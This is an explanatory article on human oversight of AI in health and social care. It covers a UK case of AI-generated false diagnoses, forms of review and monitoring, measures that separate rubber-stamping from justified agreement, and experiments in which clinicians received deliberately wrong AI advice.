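# Human Oversight of AI in Health and Social Care Decisions

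## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI in care?

Human oversight of AI in health and social care means that a person reviews what the AI produces and can reject, change or stop it, before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use AI to read scans, estimate risks, write notes and decide on payments. Social care agencies, which provide non-medical support with daily living, protection and welfare, use it to rate needs and dangers. The usual safeguard against mistakes is a professional who checks the result.

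A case from London shows how that check can take place and still fail. In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, though no doctor had ever told him he had the disease. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that his medical record contained an entry "generated by Annie AI". Annie, made by Anima Health, summarises the documents that a general practice receives and suggests codes for the patient's file. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about the time the entry appeared, but the entry did not mention it. It listed chest pain, shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with their doses. The source document supposedly came from a "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road, Health City.

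A person had reviewed this entry. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that a medical summariser, who condenses documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and begun a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. Noble called it "a one-off case of human error" and said that a human reviews every document before the practice files it. Another NHS employee, whom Nolan does not name, thought such mistakes "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

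The summariser read the text and saw that it was wrong, which is the step people usually worry about, but their objection did not change the record. Oversight therefore requires a person to notice a problem, judge it, and make sure that judgment takes effect, and a lapse at any step lets the error through. A nurse caught this error by luck, by questioning the diagnosis at an unrelated blood test when the patient was there to deny it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) listed Annie as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category of medical device, which includes bandages. According to Nolan, tools in that class need a clinician's review before their output enters the record, so the low-risk label depended on the step that failed.

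### What the professional sees

How much a reviewer can catch depends on what they can compare the output with, which varies a good deal between kinds of tool.

Human oversight is most favourable when AI reads medical images, because the radiologist has the same scan on which the software marks a suspected tumour or fracture. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* discusses PI-RADSAI, a system for prostate MRI. Radiologists can confirm, modify or reject its assessments, using facts about the patient that the software lacks. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, radiologists ordinarily review and edit AI output before it enters the official record. Even in this setting, rejecting the output can be difficult. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and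 sees a harmless cyst where an AI tool flags probable cancer. Accepting the flag may put the patient through needless treatment. Overriding it means doing paperwork, reassuring a worried patient, and facing legal exposure if the software turns out to be right.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. For example, it may warn a ward nurse that a patient is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse can examine the patient, call a doctor or dismiss the warning. The nurse has no scan to check the risk score against, because the score concerns something that may not have happened yet. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says the people who receive these scores often have "limited insight" into how the AI reached its conclusion. Toro-Tobon and colleagues add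 that hospitals often build their own emergency department risk scores, many of which no regulator has looked at.

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI models that learn from text and can write and answer questions. They give advice in prose, so a GP can describe a patient and get back a likely diagnosis with reasons. Unlike a score alone, these reasons give the GP something to check against guidelines or the patient, though a fluent reason can be wrong. The GP also supplies the facts, so the answer will not account for a symptom the GP leaves out, and the GP may not notice the omission when checking it.

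Clinicians now probably review AI-written notes more often than any other AI output. Around 40% of UK GPs reportedly use AI scribes (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*). Gordon (2026), a family physician in New Jersey, describes the routine in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*. She asks the patient's permission and sets her phone on the desk to record. At the end, the software transcribes the conversation and an LLM turns the transcript into a draft note. Most systems, she writes, delete the recording after a set period. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, staff must check such notes and letters before adding them to the record, and remain responsible for their accuracy. The summariser in London could compare Annie's text with the hospital's letter, but a doctor checking a scribe's note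 has mainly their own memory of the visit.

Errors in these notes can be hard to spot because the notes read well. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts a test in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock visit, the clinician proposed a rigid thumb splint, then settled on a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. This error came from one product in one staged consultation. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a more serious error involving a real patient, who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. According to the Hebrew report on the news site Ynet, the urologist who sent the letter apologised and corrected it but could not establish how the claim had got in.

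Tools that allocate care recommend who gets what. Some turn an assessment of a disabled person's needs into a number of care hours; others suggest whether an insurer should pay a claim. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes an insurer's reviewer who sees a queue of recommendations, each with a confidence score and a suggested action. The reviewer studies the complex ones, looks over the rest for oddities and approves the batch, and the system records a name and a time. Knight writes for a software vendor and offers this as an illustration, without saying how many insurers work this way. The reviewer in this example works from a file and a suggestion, without the patient present.

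### Before, during and after

In all the reviews so far, a person must approve the output before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. It is the only form of oversight that can protect the patient in question from a harmful output, and it requires a professional's attention for every output.

Monitoring works on the system as a whole while it runs. Staff track how often the tool is wrong, for whom, and whether that is changing, and they can restrict it or switch it off. Staff with hospital-wide totals can see that the rate of false alarms has doubled, which a doctor who meets two in a week cannot know. AI products can change in use. "They learn, they adapt, they drift," the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told the BBC, as Eastern Eye reported. In September 2026, a National Commission that the MHRA had set up recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices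 throughout their working life and a supervised trial stage for new models, similar to a learner driver's L-plates (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The British government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations (Patient Safety Learning, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026).

Oversight appears limited in practice. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Hospitals may monitor tools without publishing anything about it, so this is stronger evidence of what studies report than of what hospitals do.

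Audit comes later still, when people check a sample of outputs that have already taken effect. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* gives the example of Oxipit, whose software reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from the radiologists' list, while a human regularly audits a sample. (Hardian is a consultancy, and Oxipit is its client.) An audit can measure the error rate and lead to a correction. It helps a patient whose abnormal X-ray the software passed as normal only if that X-ray happens to be in the sample, and even then the help comes late.

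The choice among these forms becomes more pressing with agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out steps themselves. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when AI acts on information rather than only producing it, its output is causally closer to what happens to the patient. A clinician can check a draft letter before signing it, but when a system books a scan itself, a reviewer can approve the booking first only if someone has built in a pause.

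### Words for good and bad reliance

Most of the terms for failures in human review come from research on how people work with automated machines. Their everyday meanings overlap, so the table gives each term a single definition.

| Term | Meaning | Example in care |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Approving an output without examining whether it is right for the case | A GP signs an AI-written referral letter unread |
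| Deference | Following AI advice in place of one's own judgment of the case, whether or not the advice is right | A social worker rates a child as high-risk because the tool did |
| Automation bias | The tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment | An endocrinologist who has recognised a harmless cyst drops that view when the AI flags cancer |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong machine advice | The endocrinologist orders a biopsy of the cyst |
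| Omission error | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | A nurse overlooks early sepsis on a night when no alert appears |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is correct | A radiologist dismisses a correct flag on a small lung tumour |

Deferring to an AI can help patients, as when a GP who knows little about a rare disease follows a correct recommendation. Rubber-stamping will also usually lead to the right result if the tool is good, because most of its outputs are correct. But a reviewer who rubber-stamps would approve a wrong output just as readily, and an approval looks the same in the log whether the output was right or wrong. Measuring reliance therefore takes more than counting approvals.

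Automation bias is a tendency that produces commission and omission errors. Under-reliance is the opposite tendency and gets less attention, although a tumour that a radiologist misses by distrusting the software is as dangerous as one missed by trusting it. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* therefore sets the aim as trust that fits the tool, "neither reflexively dismissing the AI nor blindly accepting its outputs". The summariser in London fits none of these descriptions, because they judged Annie's text correctly but pressed the wrong button.

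### Why institutions rely on it

Institutions most often give safety as the reason for human oversight. *News and views*, an article on AI for dentists, says that humans bring "professional judgement, context, and accountability". A clinician may know that the patient cannot swallow tablets, or that the X-ray shows an old injury, when the software has no record of either.

Oversight also means accountability. A licensed professional who signs can explain the decision to the patient and answer for it to a regulator or a court. The arrangement also suits the makers of the tools. According to the newsletter rationals, the MHRA clarified in July 2026 that software which only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review falls outside the rules for medical devices, whereas software that acts without such review falls inside them. A reviewer's presence can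 therefore determine how much scrutiny the product itself receives. Hardian Health calls the clinician in the loop a "crutch" that manufacturers use to move risk onto users. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports clinicians facing legal claims, is quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* warning of clinicians becoming a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong.

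Patients' consent also depends on a professional checking the AI's work. In a poll of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 69% said they would feel more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text. Healthwatch, a body that speaks for patients in England, also collected stories from people who had found errors that their clinicians had missed. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, a person with Parkinson's disease said, "It's always good to know that someone is supervising the decision." People who agree to AI on the condition that a professional supervises it have not consented to its use without real supervision.

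### The charge that it only reassures

In the spring of 2026, two leading medical journals published articles making roughly that accusation. In The BMJ in May, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, and that the clinician cannot serve as a failsafe. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. According to the BMJ article, this advice rests on the "fragile assumption" that people already working at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and reliably detect the errors of complex systems whose workings they often cannot inspect.

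In The Lancet on 6 June, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, and "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They attribute this partly to time pressure and automation bias. In poorer countries, where one clinician may have an enormous number of patients, they think that assuming a reviewer is always available may even add to the risk. They also argue that even a rested and careful reviewer, working alone and treated as neutral, will tend to miss the existing inequities that AI can spread on a large scale and the harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations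 that design and deploy the tools.

The argument about inequity is a reason to add monitoring and audit to individual review, since only someone who looks across patients can see a pattern among them. It does not show that individual review fails to catch the wrong answer in front of the reviewer. Both articles argue this from claims about how clinicians behave, and neither reports a new experiment. "Often" is a claim about frequency, and testing it requires a way to tell an empty approval from a sound one, as well as evidence of what professionals do when the AI's answer is wrong.

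## How can rubber-stamping be told apart from justified agreement?

A clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations may be signing them unread, or may have checked every case and agreed because the AI was right 95% of the time. The difference is how the clinician would have treated a wrong recommendation, which the acceptance rate does not measure.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from heart failure. An AI recommends that a patient start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. An early-career clinician, who accepts 95% of the system's suggestions, also accepts, but without weighing this case. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines favour the drug but has never started a patient on it alone,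 so he overrides the AI and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A tally would show two approvals and one rejection, but only the internist's response is good evidence about the recommendation.

Studies have mostly counted how often clinicians agree with AI advice or change their decisions, although these counts cannot on their own separate rubber-stamping from justified agreement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, of which 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Eight of these measured agreement with the AI, seven measured how often clinicians changed their decision, and two measured agreement with advice that was wrong. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* presents a fall in overrides from 87.64% to 33.29% as a substantial improvement. It may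 have been one, but overrides would also fall if clinicians had stopped checking the advice.

### The four outcomes

The advice is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on these four combinations. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The table applies these measures to two imaginary reviewers who see the same 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each override 50.

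| Outcome | AI's advice | Final decision | Share of all cases | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | Right | Right | (1 − e)(1 − f) | 895 | 855 |
| Wrong override | Right | Wrong | (1 − e)f | 5 | 45 |
| Correct override | Wrong | Right | e·d | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong acceptance | Wrong | Wrong | e(1 − d) | 55 | 95 |

Wrong acceptance covers both commission and omission errors, and a wrong override is under-reliance. Adding the two rows that end in a wrong decision gives

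final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The AI alone would have an error of e. Review takes away e·d of that and adds (1 − e)f, so it improves on the AI alone only if

e·d > (1 − e)f

Reviewer A ends with 60 errors and Reviewer B with 140, while the AI alone makes 100. Both reviewers accepted 95% of the advice.

Reviewer B's figures are exactly what chance would produce. Someone who overrode one recommendation in twenty at random would, on average, overturn 5 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if a reviewer cannot tell right advice from wrong, the expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's own, however often the reviewer overrides. Reviewer B may have thought hard about every case and would still have made fewer errors by approving every recommendation unread. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises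 auditors to read correction rates alongside reviews of individual cases, since a high rate is not in itself good oversight.

The condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. At an error rate of 10%, correct recommendations outnumber incorrect ones by nine to one, so d has to be more than nine times f. At 5%, d has to be more than nineteen times f.

People can also start accepting more advice without judging it any better. In an experiment on used-car prices, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) gave 240 participants an AI adviser that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement was not a good reason to do so, because the AI was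 right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed. When the two conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change what participants decided.

All of this assumes that overriding wrong advice yields the right answer. That is always true when there are only two options, such as cancer or no cancer. However, a GP who rightly rejects a diagnosis of angina may replace it with another wrong diagnosis. If Reviewer A had spotted the same 45 wrong recommendations but found the right answer for only 30 of them, there would be 75 errors instead of 60. The formula also counts every error equally, but a hospital may reasonably accept several needless scans to avoid one missed cancer.

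### What each measure catches and misses

Estimating d and f requires knowing which advice was wrong and what the clinician would have decided without it. The most complete method is to record the clinician's own judgment before the AI's answer appears, then the AI's answer, then the final decision. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend this method for thyroid tools. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used it.

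Two rates can be calculated from such records. Among cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines a cruder measure, the "switch fraction", as all switches towards the AI divided by all initial disagreements. This measure counts good and bad switches together.

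Researchers need to report the two rates together because one alone can mislead. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, four of them medical. When people disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, which looks like healthy scepticism. But when they disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Mostly they stuck with their first answer. The paper uses signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a signal from noise, to measure people's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general willingness to take advice. The same distinction applies to d and f. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious will override more of everything, so both rates rise, and only better discernment widens the gap between them.

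Recording clinicians' judgments before and after they see the AI's advice also has limits. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the first judgment already matched the AI's. If both were wrong, the clinician's approval adds to the final error count but doesn't show whether they deferred to the AI. Asking for a first judgment also changes the behaviour being measured. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent first judgment, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it.

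A simulation with 13 Spanish family doctors shows how much agreement can arise without any deference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations with virtual patients. A diagnostic assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see it in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its error in 56% of cases if they could see it and 39% if they could not, after statistical adjustment. Doctors cannot defer to a suggestion they never saw, so they must have made many of these mistakes independently, on cases that the study had chosen for their difficulty. Deference could explain at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. Counting every agreement with wrong advice as deference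 would have roughly tripled that estimate. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations.

A narrower measure counts only the cases in which a clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers call these negative consultations. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. About 7% of cases were negative consultations. This measure captures the harm people fear from automation bias more directly than an agreement rate does, but it leaves out under-reliance and every case in which the expert began wrong and the AI confirmed the error. Estimates may also drift over two weeks without any advice, so the AI may not have caused every switch.

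For answers on a scale, such as a drug dose, researchers often use "weight of advice", the distance a person moved from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the AI's. A pathologist who changes an estimate from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% has a weight of 0.5. The measure does not show whether the change was wise, and it is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's.

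Researchers, or a hospital running a drill, can insert recommendations that they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. This avoids the problem of not knowing which recommendations are correct. It is also faster than waiting for real errors. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a clinician must review about 1,000 recommendations to meet 50 errors, while a drill can supply 50 in an afternoon. However, planted errors are less realistic. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI that they were told was real, and did far worse when the suggestions were wrong. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists may be more alert than usual when errors are that frequent, or less alert when no patient is at stake, and the test cannot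 show which.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, because the software already logs it. Approving a ten-page summary in four seconds is strong evidence that nobody checked it, although a short review can be sound when the case is simple. A long review is much weaker evidence of checking, since the clinician may have left the screen open while on the phone. Consultations in the Spanish simulation lasted 10.7% longer with the assistant, but it is unclear from that figure alone whether clinicians spent the extra time scrutinising its suggestions or only reading them.

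Asking clinicians how much they trust an AI tool is a poor way to tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### What an override means

Many systems ask clinicians to give a reason when they override. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company called Altitude, sort overrides into five kinds, according to where the disagreement comes from:

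- **Context:** the clinician knows something the system does not, for instance that the patient has stopped taking their tablets.
- **Judgment:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees, as when an internist rejects the SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is too high.
- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees, but has no time to discuss the drug at this visit.
- **Protocol:** a clinic rule requires a cardiologist's approval.
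- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

A judgment override may show that the advice was wrong, and a context override may show that it was based on incomplete facts. The other three types can all occur when the AI was right, so an override rate that combines all five types will make f look like d.

The same confusion can damage the tool if its makers train it on clinicians' responses. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors override the heart failure drug because they are unsure how to start it. A system trained on the raw count will treat the drug as a poor choice and stop suggesting it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". It is hard to undo, because once the suggestion disappears, clinicians can no longer accept it and so show that it was a good one. They propose estimating each clinician's skill in each area and giving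 more weight to overrides by skilled clinicians.

That answer is partly circular, as the researchers who proposed it acknowledge. The system rates clinicians by how well its model predicts their choices, but it learned that model from the same clinicians. If the most skilled doctors share a bad habit, the weighting will amplify it. The framework is based on a single deployment, and the researchers are still testing its predictions.

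Logged reasons are also unreliable as data. Clinicians pick them hurriedly from a short menu, and Singh and colleagues regard even ten seconds of form-filling as too much when dozens of recommendations arrive each hour. Their architecture treats a reason such as "not comfortable initiating" as a "noisy label" to weigh against other signs, including how colleagues responded to the same advice. Most systems also ask for a reason only when the clinician disagrees, so approvals, where rubber-stamping happens, go unexplained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring a documented reason for agreement too, but a clinician who approves recommendations without reading them can also select a reason without reading it.

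### Why real care rarely shows who was right

Hospitals may not be able to replace these measures by looking at what happened to the patients. Singh and colleagues place much of their hope in patient outcomes, which they use as the outside check on their model, but they are also frank about the difficulties.

A patient receives only one course of treatment. If the nurse practitioner refers his heart failure patient to a cardiologist and the patient is admitted to hospital while waiting, the override looks like a mistake, but the patient might also have been admitted on the drug. Comparing many patients does not remove the problem, because clinicians do not override at random. They may override more often for patients who are sicker than the data suggest, which would make overrides appear harmful. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences, but not easily for what the clinician noticed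 and did not record.

Outcome records are also incomplete. Patients change insurer or get treated elsewhere, and a slow loss of mobility may leave no record, although hospital admissions and deaths are well documented.

In diagnosis, evidence about whether a doctor was right to agree with an AI is systematically incomplete. Li and Wang describe the problem for thyroid nodules, where examining the tissue after surgery gives the firmest answer, but surgeons operate only on patients whose earlier tests looked suspicious. Researchers call this partial verification. If the AI flags a nodule and the doctor agrees, a biopsy or an operation may follow and show whether they were right. If the AI calls a nodule harmless and the doctor agrees, usually nobody looks further, and a missed cancer may surface years later or never. Hospitals therefore have the least evidence about cases where doctors accept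 false reassurance, which are the most important cases for detecting rubber-stamping.

Following up patients who had no surgery would recover some of these cases. So would having a second expert, who has not seen the AI's output, audit a sample of agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing such a sample. The second expert may well make the same mistake on the same difficult scan, however. Research in real care also remains scarce. Jackson and colleagues found that only two of their 45 studies took place in working clinical settings.

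## Do clinicians catch wrong AI advice when it is planted in experiments?

Researchers were giving clinicians faulty software long before LLMs existed. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early studies and proposed counting negative consultations, in which a user switches from a right answer to the software's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report that the rates in that review ran from 6% to 11% across medical specialties. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 review examined how hard it is for users to verify the software's output. Pooled results from studies of tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs suggest that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who errs in 20 of 100 cases alone would err in about 25 with faulty advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues,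 2017) found that participants made both omission and commission errors when prescribing with software alerts. Interruptions and harder tasks made no difference to these errors. Correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing mistakes, which is why hospitals kept the software.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists using a simulated AI that gave 40 suggestions, 12 of them wrong. The radiologists placed each mammogram in a BI-RADS category, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Eleven radiologists were inexperienced, eleven were moderately experienced and five were very experienced. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America.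 The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the supposed AI suggested a category that was too high, it biased inexperienced readers' ratings upwards more than three times as strongly as those of very experienced readers (4.0 against 1.2 on the study's measure of bias).

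The fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice. Nobody read the mammograms without the AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column and wrong ones lowered those in the second, so the gap includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice.

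The first column also shows under-reliance, as the radiologists departed from correct suggestions about one time in five. The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions and overrode about 20% of the right ones, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. If the rates in the table held across the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced group got about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%. Approving every suggestion unread would have got 70% right. The figures may understate how well readers spotted wrong suggestions, because some may have rejected one and then chosen another wrong category.

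*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, included the unaided reading that Dratsch and colleagues left out. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were false and pointed to harmless variations in the arteries. For the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Because there were only a few readers at each level of experience, the apparent immunity of the most experienced may not hold in a larger group.

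A false mark gives the reader something to examine, but when software misses a cancer, the reader has to find it unprompted and may search less carefully because no prompt appeared. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The sample of readers was small and the researchers had deliberately included many such errors, but the same people read the same cases with and without the AI.

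The researchers in the mammography experiment wrote the AI's mistakes, but the 2026 pathology experiment on tumour-cell percentages used a working AI that made its own. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest, because it had been trained on one collection of images and some of the test images came from others. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold that one kind of genetic test requires. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched from the other side of 25% to the AI's side. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

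The same AI did, however, bring the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage on average. When they had no time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. A tool can therefore improve estimates overall and still do more harm than good at the point where a treatment decision depends on the number.

The pathologists gave less weight to poor advice than to good. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, their final answer relied on the AI about three times as heavily as on their own judgment. When it was further from the truth, they relied on their own judgment about twice as heavily as on the AI. Some of this apparent discernment may be a statistical effect. A pathologist whose first estimate was badly off would probably come closer to the truth, and so to an accurate AI estimate, on a second look two weeks later, even if they ignored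 the advice. A group that made both estimates without the AI would show how much of the movement happens without its advice.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it (19 of 280 in each case), but the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth against 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues caution that a timer on each image may not imitate the pressure pathologists usually feel, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

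### An AI with a built-in bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included cases without AI in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, so they could measure AI's help and harm separately. Between April 2022 and January 2023 they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for a vignette study, in which professionals judge written cases instead of live patients. Each case gave the symptoms, test results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

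Clinicians' baseline accuracy on two cases without AI was 73.0%. Six more cases came with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had systematically biased. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If these effects held in real use, a tool would reduce clinicians' average accuracy once it was biased in more than about a fifth of cases.

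An average could still hide the harm, because a systematic bias tends to affect one kind of patient. A tool that misreads only the X-rays of very old people might improve a hospital's overall accuracy while regularly misleading doctors about those patients.

Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the AI's predictions, which regulators have recommended as a way for clinicians to spot a model's mistakes. The biased models' mistakes should have been easy to spot, because the explanations showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Even with explanations, accuracy with the biased model was 9.1 percentage points below the baseline. This was 2.3 points better than with the biased model alone, but the difference was not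 statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a gain of about 7 points. Explanations may therefore help a little, but most of the lost accuracy remained. The clinicians' median age was 34, so the result is weaker evidence about doctors late in their careers.

The studies by Dratsch and Jabbour predate the use of LLM tools in clinical work. The software they tested gave a category or a probability, and any explanation came as an image rather than the written argument a chatbot gives.

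### Errors in a chatbot's advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors from Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ordinary reference sources. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

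The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. The paper's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), from a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores. With only 22 doctors in each group, random assignment can easily leave one group with a slight advantage. The adjustment widened the gap, which implies that, on the factors in the model, the group with the flawed advice would have scored slightly higher than the other if both had received the same advice.

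Both figures also average the effect over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points each. Scores varied much more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 against 19.7), which fits this reading because those doctors would have done well on some cases and badly on others. Participants did not have to use the chatbot, and about 70% in each group did, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. The effect on doctors who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger still.

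The errors also made doctors' top diagnosis less accurate. It was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

The trial shows that trained doctors remained vulnerable, but not whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that without an untrained group, nobody can tell whether the 20 hours of training prevented an even larger drop.

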